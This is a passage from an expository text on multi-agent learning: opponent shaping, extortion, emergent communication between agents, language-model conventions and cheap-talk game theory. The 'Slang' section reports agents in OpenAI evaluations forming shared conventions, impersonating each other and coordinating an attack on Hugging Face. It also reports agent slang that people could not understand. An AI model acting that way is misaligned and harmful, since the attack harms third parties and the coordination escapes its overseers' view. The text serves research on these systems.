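The ordinary gradient lowers agent 1's probability of cooperating, whether the partner has just cooperated or defected, so agent 1 moves towards constant defection. LOLA raises that probability after the partner cooperates and lowers it after the partner defects, which moves agent 1 towards tit-for-tat. Once agent 1 plays tit-for-tat, the partner learns to cooperate more because it now gains by doing so, whereas it gained by cooperating less when agent 1 ignored its moves.

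In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, each agent received −1 per round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Over 50 training runs with exact gradients, pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98 per round, while pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06. Play was consistent with tit-for-tat 81% of the time for LOLA agents and about 21% of the time for ordinary learners. The LOLA figure fell to 66% when the agents had to estimate their gradients from sampled games.

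"Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" also tests LOLA in the Coin Game, where a red and a blue agent each get a point for any coin they pick up, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Ordinary learners took coins regardless of colour, while about 80% of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour.

### What a shaping agent has to know

The basic version of LOLA needs the other agent's weights, payoffs and learning rule. It also assumes that the other agent is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents play each other. *COLA* (2022) describes this behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent tries to shape the other without allowing for being shaped itself. Later methods relaxed different ones of these assumptions.

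| Method | Main change | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA with opponent modelling | Estimates the other's policy from its moves | The other's payoffs and learning rule |
| Stable Opponent Shaping | Mixes LOLA with a rule that has stronger convergence guarantees | The same information as LOLA |
| COLA | Makes the two agents' assumptions about each other consistent | The same information as LOLA |
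| M-FOS | Learns by trial and error over many episodes of the other's learning | Both policies, in simple matrix games |
| SHAPER | Uses one network that acts on its own history | New training for each game |

Opponent modelling had a cost. In the Coin Game, it reduced the share of own-colour coins from about 80% to 60%.

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DUOS, a method that learns the rule for updating an agent's policy. After each match, a trained network takes the agent's own experience and payoff table as input and changes the agent's policy. During use, the network has no access to the other agent's weights, policy, rewards or learning rule. DUOS had the best average normalised score in a tournament covering five games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game.

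The training did use opponents with known behaviour, though. In the first stage, 40% of training was against ordinary learners and another 40% was self-play, in which both agents received credit for their average return. This directly rewards a good joint result, so DUOS's success with copies of itself doesn't come purely from self-interest.

### From extortion to cooperation

Shaping can also make another agent worse off. In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, a LOLA agent paired with an ordinary learner averaged −1.28 per round, while the learner averaged −1.54. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, found a much larger gap when they trained two copies of the language model Gemma 2, with about two billion weights, on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. When both were ordinary learners, each ended up earning 1 per round. When one was a shaper, trained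 on its total return while the other went through several updates, the shaper earned 3.96 and the other 0.10. The exploited model would have earned at least 1 by always defecting.

In stag hunt, where the shaper's best outcome is also best for its partner, the same method raised each player's average payoff from 1.30 to 3.96.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues show how attempts at extortion can lead to cooperation. Their agents' networks read the history of an episode, so the agents can adapt to a partner during the game without changing their weights. Each agent played half of its 100-round games with another learning agent and half with a randomly chosen fixed policy, and had to infer from its partner's moves which kind it was playing with.

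Playing against fixed policies rewarded agents for adapting quickly. But an agent that adapts can be extorted, and a new agent trained against a frozen copy of one learned to extort it. When Weis and colleagues then trained two extorters together, each pushed the other into cooperating more. Agents trained on the full mixture of fixed policies and other learners also learned to cooperate, but those that played only other learners, or were told who their partner was, ended in mutual defection.

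This method removes LOLA's assumption about how the partner learns and needs only ordinary reinforcement learning. The evidence so far comes from small networks in one game, where a partner's behaviour is easy to identify from its moves.

### Testing with unfamiliar co-players

Agents that cooperate with their training partners may fail with others, as the Hanabi agents did when their conventions differed. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a test for this. Melting Pot has 21 games, including versions of Harvest and Cleanup, and more than 80 test scenarios. Developers may train agents in the games as much as they like, but each scenario adds co-players that the agents did not train with. For example, one co-player in Cleanup cleans only when others do.

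In some scenarios, the tested agents are a minority and have to fit in with the background group. In others, they are the majority and have to deal with a few unfamiliar agents. In a third kind, copies of one agent fill every place, which shows what would happen if everyone behaved that way. An agent that always leaves the cleaning to others might do well in a mixed group but would fail this test.

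Leibo and colleagues compared agents trained on their own rewards with "prosocial" agents trained on the group's average reward. In stag hunt, some prosocial agents scored about as well as selfish ones during training but worse in the test scenarios, because they had learned only to cooperate and defectors could exploit them. Prosocial agents also did worse overall, but in Cleanup they were the only agents to do significantly better than random play.

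### Language models in social dilemmas

Pretrained language models already tend to cooperate or defect in these games. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments in which Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 were surprisingly cooperative over 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. More recent models in *CoopEval* (2026) defected throughout in social dilemmas that had no added mechanisms to support cooperation. The games differed, so the change may not be due to the models alone.

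Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, further trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families by self-play, rewarding each agent for its own score. In the prisoner's dilemma with neutrally labelled moves, all the models cooperated to some extent at first, then drifted towards defection. Training also led to greedy play in two games about dividing items.

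They then used Advantage Alignment, an opponent-shaping method that avoids LOLA's expensive second derivatives. An advantage, A, is how much better an action turns out than expected. Agent 1 replaces its usual advantage at time t with

$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\,A^2_t \sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k$$

γ discounts distant steps and β sets the strength of the shaping. The sum is positive if the game has recently gone well for agent 1, and training then favours actions that help agent 2. If the game has gone badly, training favours actions that hurt agent 2. The reward has no term for reciprocity, but the shaping term builds something close to it into the update, so reciprocity is less clearly emergent here than fort building is in hide-and-seek. The method needs the other agent's advantages only during training.

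In the prisoner's dilemma, Qwen 2.5 agents with seven billion weights averaged 2.96 per round with the extra term and 1.0 without it.

### More than a higher joint score

A joint score can't show whether agents are cooperating, because the Harvest agents raised their joint score by shooting each other. A better test is whether an agent gives up an immediate gain to help its partner, and whether it stops helping if the partner doesn't reciprocate.

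Piche and colleagues' game Trust-and-Split allows both checks. In each round, two players divide ten coins, which are worth 10 points each to one player and 1 point each to the other. They exchange messages, and then each says how many coins they want. Together they score the most if the player who values the coins less leaves them all to the other, relying on the other to return the favour when the values change. The table gives average points per round.

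| Training | With itself | Against a greedy agent | Greedy agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward (greedy) | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The agents trained on the sum of rewards had the highest joint score. They gave up coins to help their partners, but kept doing so when a partner gave nothing back. The Advantage Alignment agents had a lower joint score but lost little to a greedy partner. In one recorded game, an agent responded to a greedy proposal with a greedy proposal of its own, then went back to cooperating when its partner did.

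Piche and colleagues also trained new agents to earn as much as possible from a fixed partner. The new agent learned to take more than its share from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI set to low reasoning effort, but learned to cooperate with the Advantage Alignment agents.

In these results, as in LOLA's tit-for-tat, "cooperation" therefore means that the agents raise the joint score, give something up, and make further help depend on how the partner behaves. It doesn't require goodwill or a commitment to fairness. The agents also took advantage of partners that never retaliated, averaging 44.9 points against 37.1 for the agents trained on the sum of rewards. The training isn't yet reliable. Two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs ended in greedy play, and an attempt with another model, Olmo 3, ended in malformed text.

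## What counts as communication between trained agents

The language models that play Trust-and-Split negotiate in English, so their words already had meanings before they were trained on the game. Agents that start from random weights can send each other symbols, but these have no meaning at first. A symbol acquires a meaning only if training makes one agent use it consistently and another respond to it. It is surprisingly hard to show that both have happened.

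### How a signal gets its meaning

In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis described signalling games, in which two players can arrive at a code without agreeing on one first. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in the attic or the cellar. The sender knows where it is and shows the receiver a red or a blue card, neither of which means anything at the start. The receiver sees only the card and searches one of the two places. Both players get 1 if the receiver finds the prize and 0 otherwise.

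*Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) describes a simple way for the players to learn, using urns. The sender has one urn for each place, containing red and blue balls. The receiver has one urn for each colour of card, containing balls marked "attic" and "cellar". Every urn starts with one ball of each kind. Each player draws a ball at random from the relevant urn, does what it indicates and puts it back. If they succeed, each player adds another ball of the kind it drew to the same urn.

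Suppose that in the first round the prize is in the attic, and the sender happens to draw red and the receiver "attic". The sender then shows red for the attic two times in three, and the receiver responds to red by searching the attic two times in three. This also affects the signal for the cellar, although the prize has not been there yet. The receiver now searches the cellar only a third of the time after a red card, but still half the time after a blue one. When the prize is in the cellar, the sender is therefore rewarded more often for showing blue, and its cellar urn tends to fill up with blue balls.

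The table shows how often the players succeed if every urn has one ball that goes against the code and a growing number that follow it.

| Balls that follow the code, per urn | Chance of finding the prize |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 56% |
| 11 | 85% |
| 101 | 98% |

The information that a signal carries about a state of the world is

$$\log_2 \frac{P(\text{state} \mid \text{signal})}{P(\text{state})}$$

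At the start, a red card leaves the probability of the attic at 0.5, so it carries no information. Once the sender shows red only for the attic, a red card raises that probability to 1 and carries one bit. The opposite code would have worked equally well, so the code is a convention, like the choice of lever in the coordination game described earlier.

According to *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (2011), Argiento and colleagues showed that urn players in this two-state game eventually reach a perfect code. In larger games, a pair can settle on a worse outcome. With a third place, the garage, and a green card, the sender might show red for both the attic and the cellar, and use blue and green for the garage. The receiver can then find the prize at most two times in three, and neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

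### Messages as actions, and gradients through the channel

*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) compared two ways of training neural networks to send messages within a team. Both use Q-learning, an alternative to the policy gradient. The network estimates the return for each available action, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Training moves the estimates closer to the rewards that follow.

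Reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL) treats a message as one more kind of action. The network has an extra output for each possible message and learns each message's value by trial and error.

This gives the sender very little to learn from. In an example from Foerster and colleagues, agent 1 sees a random bit s₁ and sends a one-bit message. Agent 2 sees its own random bit s₂, receives the message and chooses a, which is also 0 or 1. The reward is

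$$r = (-1)^{s_1 + s_2 + a}$$

so the team gets 1 if the three numbers add up to an even number and −1 if they don't. Agent 2 could win every time if it knew s₁. But as long as it ignores the message, wins and losses are equally common whatever agent 1 sends, so every message has an average value of 0. And as long as agent 1 sends messages at random, agent 2 gains nothing by attending to them. Chance can break this deadlock, as it does with the urns, but that becomes less likely as the number of possible codes grows.

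Differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL) gives the sender direct feedback. During training, the message m is a number that passes straight from the sender's network into the listener's. The training program can calculate how the listener's error, L, would change if the message were slightly higher or lower, and carry the calculation back to the sender's weights θ:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial m}\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial \theta}$$

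A listener with random weights already reacts slightly to its input, so the sender gets a useful signal even before the agents share a code. After training, the program rounds each message to 0 or 1. To prepare for this, it adds noise to the messages during training. The noise blurs values in the middle of the range, so the network learns to use two clearly different values.

One test was a riddle about prisoners. Each day a randomly chosen prisoner enters a room, where they can see and flip a light switch. The prisoner may also announce that everyone has visited the room, which earns the team 1 if true and −1 if false. With three prisoners, both RIAL and DIAL found an optimal strategy within 5,000 episodes. In DIAL's code, the switch showed whether one or two prisoners had already visited. With four prisoners, RIAL agents with separate networks did no better than agents that couldn't communicate,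 while DIAL agents that shared a network did best.

In another test, two agents each saw a handwritten digit and had to guess the other's after exchanging four one-bit messages. RIAL failed to learn the task, while DIAL learned a binary code for the ten digits. The code is emergent because nobody specified which bits should stand for which digit. But the sender learned it using information from inside the listener's network, which independently trained agents would not have.

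### Signalling without listening

In these tests the agents could not do well without using the messages. In games where they can also succeed by other means, it is less clear whether their messages matter. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) therefore separates two requirements. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if the messages it receives change its behaviour. Both are matters of degree, and most measures then in use detected only signalling.

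Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents with the policy gradient on games with a single move each. Both agents saw the payoff tables, which changed at random every round, and exchanged messages before moving. The messages were cheap talk, meaning that they cost nothing and bound nobody. To measure signalling, the researchers calculated the speaker consistency, which is the mutual information between an agent's message m and its own next action a:

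$$SC = \sum_a \sum_m p(a,m)\,\log\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}$$

The measure is 0 if an agent's message reveals nothing about its next action. It was clearly higher than for random messages, and one agent in a pair visibly signalled its next move. Lowe and colleagues then repeated the training, but replaced every message with a random symbol before the partner received it.

| Training condition | 2×2 payoffs | 4×4 payoffs | 8×8 payoffs |
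|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Scrambled messages | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Message output never trained | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Agents appeared to signal just as much when their messages never arrived, because the messages still correlated with their actions. This correlation came from computing both from the same internal features of the network. Training sorted those features by the action the agent was about to take, so even an untrained message output partly reflected that action. When Lowe and colleagues used separate networks for actions and messages, the correlation almost disappeared.

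To test for listening, they intervened on the message. They held the situation o fixed, gave the listener each possible message in turn, and measured how much its action probabilities changed. In slightly simplified notation, the causal influence of communication in one situation is

$$\sum_m p(m)\sum_a \pi(a \mid o,m)\,\log\frac{\pi(a \mid o,m)}{\bar\pi(a \mid o)}$$

where π is the listener's policy and π̄ is its average over the messages. Changing the message had almost no effect in 89% of the games with two actions per player and in 99.9% of those with eight. The listeners had little reason to pay attention, since the payoff tables already allowed them to predict the other agent's move about as well.

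A test for listening has to hold the situation fixed, because averaging over situations can hide real listening. Suppose one agent always announces its move truthfully and the other always makes the best reply. With random payoffs, the best reply to "A" is A in half the games and B in the other half. Across all the games, the message and the reply look unrelated, although the listener used every message. Deleting the messages can make useless messages look useful, because a network may play badly just because a blank channel is unfamiliar.

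Evidence for communication has to show both that a message depends on something the sender knows or intends and that changing the message changes what the listener does. Listening alone isn't enough, because an agent that changes its move in response to random noise is listening but learns nothing about the sender.

### Learned messages and communicated plans

A more recent experiment shows how much the choice of test matters. Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh (2025), in *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, had two agents move to two different goals on a six-by-six grid, with a one-bit message at each step. In a version where both agents could see everything, agent 1 moved up 13.5% of the time after receiving a 0 and 4.5% after a 1. This difference suggests listening, but the message and the move could both have depended on the positions of the agents and goals.

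When Hill and colleagues replaced every message with 0, the success rate fell from 89.4% to 88.6%. When the agents could see only part of the grid, the same change lowered it from 31.9% to 30.3%. Hill and colleagues take the first result as confirmation that the agents used the messages, but the drop is only 0.8 percentage points, and chance alone would often produce a gap of that size if each figure came from 1,000 test episodes.

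In another, more engineered method, each agent runs its own policy a few steps ahead in a learned model of the world, then compresses the predicted states into a message. This worked better than the one-bit messages, especially as the task became more complex. Part of the advantage may be that the plan messages could carry more information, since they had several symbols instead of a single bit. Less of this communication is emergent, because the designers decided that messages should be about plans and training only settled how to encode them.

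### Longer words for common things

A code that passes the listening test may still look little like a human language. In human languages, frequent words tend to be short (Zipf's law of abbreviation). Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, found that neural networks instead gave the most frequent inputs the longest messages, and that messages in general were close to the maximum length.

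Suppose one input comes up 90% of the time and another 10%, and the two messages have lengths 1 and 10. Giving the short message to the common input makes the average length 1.9, while the opposite assignment makes it 9.1. But the networks were not penalized for length, and longer messages seemed easier for the listener to tell apart. When Chaabouni and colleagues added a penalty for long messages, the code began to follow Zipf's law. *LazImpa* (2020) also obtained an efficient code, by combining a "lazy" speaker, trained to keep messages short, with an "impatient" listener, trained to identify the input as early as possible. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) attributes the original mismatch to the absence of pressures that people face when they speak and listen.

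### Codes made of reusable parts

A code is compositional if the meaning of a message follows from its parts and the way they combine. A compositional code can describe all 100 combinations of ten colours and ten garments with 20 words, and someone who knows "green" and "hat" can understand "green hat" the first time they hear it. A code with an unrelated symbol for each combination works just as well in a game where every combination comes up often.

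Early studies differed on whether trained agents develop compositional codes. In *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (2017), Mordatch and Abbeel trained agents in a simulated two-dimensional world, and the agents developed separate symbols for landmarks and actions. But the training included a reward that favoured a small vocabulary. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge "Naturally" in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017), Kottur and colleagues found that agents usually invented codes that solved the task almost perfectly but were not compositional. Compositional codes appeared only when the researchers restricted the agents' vocabulary and memory. These results suggest that rewarding agents only for success at the task does little to make their codes compositional.

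*Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (Chaabouni et al., 2020) found that agents don't need a compositional code to describe new combinations. Agents trained on a large enough variety of inputs could describe them, and how well they did this was unrelated to how compositional their codes were. However, new agents learned the more compositional codes more easily.

Freeborn points out a further complication, which resembles Lowe and colleagues' distinction between signalling and listening. Suppose one sender reports whether a professor is wearing a dress or a suit, and another reports whether it is red or blue. The messages are compositional, but a standard receiver in a signalling game has one urn for each complete pair of signals, so it learns the four pairs as unrelated messages. If the colour signal is lost, "dress" alone doesn't correspond to any urn, and the receiver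 can't even rule out the suits. Freeborn's alternative receivers also learn from the separate signals, so they can still use one when the other is missing.

### Foraging with four symbols

*From Grunts to Grammar* (Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports codes with several features of human language, including compositionality. Two agents move around a five-by-five grid, each seeing only the nine squares around itself, and send one of four symbols at every step. In one game, two items have different scores. Each agent sees the score of only one item, and both must pick up the more valuable one at the same time. The agents can't see each other, and they train separately, with no shared weights or gradients.

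The agents succeeded more than 95% of the time. A pair that exchanged no information would choose the right item about half the time at best, so the success rate is itself good evidence of listening.

Agents trained as a pair failed when playing with copies of themselves. Agent 1 had learned to send one code and read another, and agent 2 had learned the reverse. Two copies of agent 1 therefore both sent a code that neither could read. People can understand the sentences they produce, a property linguists call interchangeability. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues gave agents this property by training them in larger groups and sometimes pairing an agent with itself. When they arranged the group in a ring, where each agent played only with its neighbours, agents closer together developed more similar codes.

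A second game required agents to communicate about the past. Two items appeared at different times while the agents were frozen, and the agents then had to collect them in the order they had appeared. They could exchange messages only when next to each other, by which time they might no longer see the items. Their messages came to carry information about when and where an item had appeared. Communication about things removed in time or space is called displacement.

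The case for compositionality is weaker. It relies on topographic similarity, which measures whether similar situations get similar messages. This measure describes the sender's messages, so it doesn't show whether the listener interprets their parts separately. Freeborn found that standard receivers lack this ability.

### Shared names in populations of language models

Groups of language models can also settle on conventions without any change to their weights. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran groups of 24 copies of a model, using three versions of Llama and one of Claude. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. The prompt gave the payoffs (100 points for a match and −50 for a mismatch) and the agent's last five interactions, but didn't mention that the agent belonged to a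 group.

Every group converged on a single letter, most by the 15th round. In a simpler version with only two letters, Q and M, Llama 3.1 repeated its choice 99.4% of the time after a match and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. This behavior is enough to spread a letter once it becomes more common than the other.

The groups also developed preferences that the individual agents did not have at first. With an empty memory, Llama 3.1 picked M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By the third interaction it picked M 56.3% of the time, because it responded differently to mirror-image histories. After failing with M and then Q, an agent went back to M 85% of the time, but after failing with Q and then M, it went back to Q only 45% of the time. Testing the model alone, before any interaction, would not have revealed this preference.

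The researchers also added agents that always used the other letter, to see what share of such agents it would take to overturn an established convention. The share ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter.

These results concern conventions, but the agents are not communicating in Lewis's sense. In his game, the sender knows something the receiver needs, whereas a letter in this game conveys no such information. The agents only need to make the same choice, as in the game with ten levers.

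The convention also has a different source. In RIAL and DIAL, reward changes the weights, and the code remains in them afterwards. Here, the model adapts to the text in its prompt. Clearing the agents' memories would erase the convention, although the model's biases might lead the next group to the same letter. Because of pretraining, the model could also already interpret the instructions and the idea of a score before the first round.

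### Slang

In September 2026 the lab Emergence reported that agents had developed shared expressions without being asked to or rewarded for it. The agents were in Emergence World, a simulation that Akkil, Kokku and colleagues designed for studying agents over weeks or months (*Emergence World*, 2026). Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) reported that the agents ran on Claude, Gemini, Grok and other models, and that people could not understand up to half of their messages.

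*Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes phrases that started with a single agent and spread until the group no longer explained them. Agents in one world used "cold hands" for independent reviewers, and those in another used "the ledger remembers" to mean that an agent's earlier behaviour could be held against it. The study didn't show that the agents had invented a whole language or were deliberately hiding anything. Some messages were just compressed, and others used technical jargon that didn't clearly refer to anything. Emergence ran each of its eight worlds only once, so it is unknown how regularly such slang appears.

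This slang builds on English, so a newcomer could partly guess what the metaphor "the ledger remembers" means. The agents extended the language to save effort or mark a shared history, as human groups do. The foraging agents, by contrast, had to establish a meaning for each of their four symbols through reward.

Baronchelli describes another case, which the evaluators METR and Redwood documented in August 2026. During evaluations at OpenAI, agents found a shared message board and developed rules for using it. Words such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "STOP" came to affect what agents did, and some agents began signing messages cryptographically after others had impersonated them. These conventions helped the agents coordinate their projects, including an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

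Lowe and colleagues' method could show how much the slang matters. Researchers could replay a conversation from a saved point and replace "cold hands" with "independent reviewers" before the other agents read it. If the agents then acted differently, the slang would have acquired some meaning beyond the plain words; otherwise, it would be only a substitute for them. A third replay, using an unrelated phrase, would show whether the agents were responding to the expression at all. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) introduces GlossoGen, a platform for studying how communication evolves in populations of agents. It might be suitable for running this test many times.

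## Communication between agents with conflicting interests

In the game with the attic and the cellar, both players win when the receiver finds the prize. Suppose instead that the sender wins when the receiver searches the wrong place. If the cards are truthful 70% of the time, the receiver can follow them and find the prize in 70% of games. If they are false 70% of the time, the receiver can do the opposite and win just as often. Any link between the card and the prize helps the receiver, so the sender does best by picking cards at random, which leaves the receiver no reason to look at them.

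In what game theorists call a babbling equilibrium, messages carry no information and the listener ignores them. Garrido-Merchán points out that every game with cheap talk, even a fully cooperative one, has such an equilibrium, because a speaker gains nothing by sending informative messages to a listener who ignores them. Conflicting interests can make babbling the only equilibrium.

### How much a biased sender can say

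Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyzed communication between a sender and a receiver whose interests partly agree. In the standard example, the sender knows a number θ, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver hears a message from the sender and chooses a number y. The receiver loses (y − θ)² and the sender loses (y − θ − b)², where b is the sender's bias. For example, the sender could be a department head who knows how many millions a project needs, and the receiver a finance officer who wants to grant exactly that amount. With b = 0.1, the department head wants 100,000 more than the project needs.

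Exact reports can't last. If the officer believed them, the head would add 0.1 to every figure, and the officer would learn to subtract it again. But a vague report can survive. Suppose the head says only whether the need is "low" (below some cut c) or "high". The officer's best response is the middle of the range, which is c/2 after "low" and (1 + c)/2 after "high". A head whose project needs exactly c must find both reports equally good, since otherwise heads just to one side of the cut would switch. That head wants c + b, which must therefore lie halfway between the two grants:

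$$c + b = \tfrac12\left(\tfrac{c}{2} + \tfrac{1+c}{2}\right), \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = \tfrac12 - 2b$$

With b = 0.1, the cutoff between "low" and "high" is 0.3, and the officer grants 0.15 after a "low" report or 0.65 after a "high" one. A head who needs 0.25 would like 0.35. Reporting "low" gets the head 0.20 too little and reporting "high" gets 0.30 too much, so the head truthfully reports "low".

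With more than two messages, the same condition at every cut makes each interval 4b longer than the one before it. If the first has length d, then N intervals fill the range from 0 to 1 when

$$Nd + 2bN(N-1) = 1$$

Since d has to be positive, N messages are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1.

| Bias b | Most messages that carry information | Cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 |
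| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 0.25 or more | None | None |

The number of available symbols doesn't appear in the formula. Garrido-Merchán concludes that giving agents with conflicting rewards more symbols won't make their code more detailed, and that a coarse code may be the correct solution to the game rather than a failure of training.

The sender also suffers from not being believed. With b = 0.1, the head's average loss is 0.093 under babbling and 0.041 with two messages, but it would be only 0.01 if the head could somehow commit to exact honesty. (The theorem has held up, though Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, had to repair errors in its proof.)

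### Binding offers and cheap talk

*Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) tested whether neural networks with random initial weights would learn to talk when their interests conflict. Two agents divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each agent has a private value for each type of item, from 0 to 10. The agents take turns either accepting the other's latest proposal or making a new one. If they reach the turn limit without a deal, both get nothing. The limit varies randomly between 4 and 10 turns, because with a fixed limit agent A, which moves first, could wait until the end and make a lopsided offer that agent B would have to accept.

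The agents had up to two communication channels. One showed each agent's proposals to the other. Proposals were binding, so accepting one produced exactly the division proposed. The other channel carried up to six arbitrary symbols per turn, which were cheap talk (they didn't commit the sender to anything). When the proposal channel was closed, agents still made proposals but couldn't see each other's, so an agent that accepted one knew about the division only from the symbols, if at all.

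Selfish agents received the value of their own items, and prosocial agents received the sum of both agents' values. The table gives the average joint reward as a share of the maximum possible.

| Agents | Messages and visible proposals | Messages only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Prosocial | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Selfish agents used the proposals to bargain. They opened with high demands and then compromised. Agent A ended up 0.24 below the value of its first proposal, and agent B ended up 0.18 below. With only cheap talk, they did no better than with no channel. Most of their messages repeated a single symbol, and each agent proposed to take everything.

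Cao and colleagues also trained a separate network to guess the agents' private values from their messages. For prosocial pairs, it guessed agent B's values correctly 81% of the time (chance was 20%) but agent A's only 26% of the time, so B had become the speaker and A the listener. For selfish pairs, the figures were 25% and 21%, so their messages revealed almost nothing about their values.

The prosocial agents' use of proposals is less clear. With the random turn limit, they scored 0.93 with proposals alone and 0.95 with no channel. Proposals helped only when the agents always had ten turns, raising their score from 0.85 to 0.96. In the ten-turn version, selfish agents scored 0.74 with cheap talk but only 0.23 with no channel, a gap that Cao and colleagues don't explain. This gap isn't enough to show that the symbols meant anything, since a channel can change how agents train without carrying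 information.

Cao and colleagues take their results as support for the claim that language needs cooperation to emerge, and they cite Crawford and Sobel as predicting no communication once interests diverge by a finite amount. That prediction is stronger than Crawford and Sobel's theorem, under which two messages are still possible at a bias of 0.1 and communication is ruled out only from 0.25. The selfish and fully prosocial rewards that Cao and colleagues compare are also only two points on a scale of how closely the agents' interests align.

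### Incentives or the learning algorithm

*Emergent Communication under Competition* (Noukhovitch et al., 2021) studied communication across the range between fully shared and fully opposed interests. In its game, the sender and receiver each have a target on a circle, and the bias is the angle between the targets. The receiver chooses a point, and each player's loss is the distance from that point to its own target. The players' interests are identical at a bias of 0° and fully opposed at 180°, where every degree one player gains is a degree the other loses.

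A receiver that knows nothing misses both targets by an average of 90°. If the sender reveals its target exactly, the receiver can go straight to its own, which misses the sender's target by the full bias. Complete honesty is therefore better than silence for the sender only when the bias is below 90°. Noukhovitch and colleagues found that agents trained with standard methods communicated less as the bias grew, and hardly at all once it reached 120°. This fits the theory's general prediction and shows that agents can develop a code through ordinary reinforcement learning despite some conflict.

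Noukhovitch and colleagues also distinguish communication, which benefits both players, from manipulation, in which a message changes the receiver's behaviour to benefit only the sender. An agent can therefore signal and listen, in the sense defined earlier, and still be manipulated.

Noukhovitch and colleagues then returned to the negotiation game. Agent A chose to hide its proposals, which suggests that the selfish agents had failed to communicate because one of them was better off without communication. When the researchers changed the rule for ending a negotiation, the game rewarded both agents for communicating, and selfish agents learned to do so. This is the best evidence that incentives caused the original failure.

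Communication also depends on the learning algorithm. Even teammates with identical rewards can fail to develop a code, as the RIAL agents did in the digit game, so a failure to communicate isn't, on its own, evidence of conflicting interests. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) studies reward-driven learners in a version of Crawford and Sobel's game with a finite number of states. When the bias was large enough to affect incentives, the learners never settled on any equilibrium, and every simulation ended in a cycle. Senders in some states switched to messages that senders in higher states were using, which made those messages less informative, and other senders then moved to different ones. Because this exaggeration kept changing what the messages meant, the intervals in the table above poorly predict what such learners will do at any given moment.

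Selfish agents may fail to communicate because their incentives discourage it or because they cannot find a working code. One could separate these causes by giving the agents a code at the start and then training them on their own rewards. If the code broke down, the incentives would be the more likely cause, although a learner that cycles between strategies could also lose a code worth keeping. If the code survived, the earlier failure was due to the agents' inability to find one.

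The effect of conflict also depends on whether it is between speaker and listener or between teams. *On Emergent Communication in Competitive Multi-Agent Teams* (2020) had two teams compete, each with one agent that asked questions and another that answered them. Competition made codes emerge faster and improved accuracy on new cases. Teammates still shared a goal, so neither had a reason to mislead the other.

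### Rewarding influence

Another way to avoid babbling is to reward agents when their messages change what listeners do. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) did this in Harvest and Cleanup, the apple games in which agents gain individually by overharvesting or leaving the cleaning to others. The extra reward for a message is essentially the causal influence that Lowe and colleagues measured to test for listening, summed over all listeners. A listener that ignores messages adds nothing to the speaker's reward. A listener with two options that goes to the river half the time on average, but 90% of the time after this message, adds about 0.37.

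Each agent had separate outputs for messages and actions. The influence reward trained only the messages, and the reward for apples trained the actions. Jaques and colleagues argue that this keeps the messages useful, because a listener rewarded only for apples will learn to ignore a speaker whose messages lead it to collect fewer. In both games, agents with the influence reward learned faster and collected more apples as a group for most of training. In Cleanup, the best-performing setting gave the message output no reward for apples.

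The agents listened only some of the time, and a speaker's influence was above its own average in fewer than 10% of time steps. Across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, agents that were more open to influence tended to earn more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Jaques and colleagues see this as evidence that the messages contained useful information. The correlations are suggestive, but a well-trained network may both listen more and collect more apples without one causing the other.

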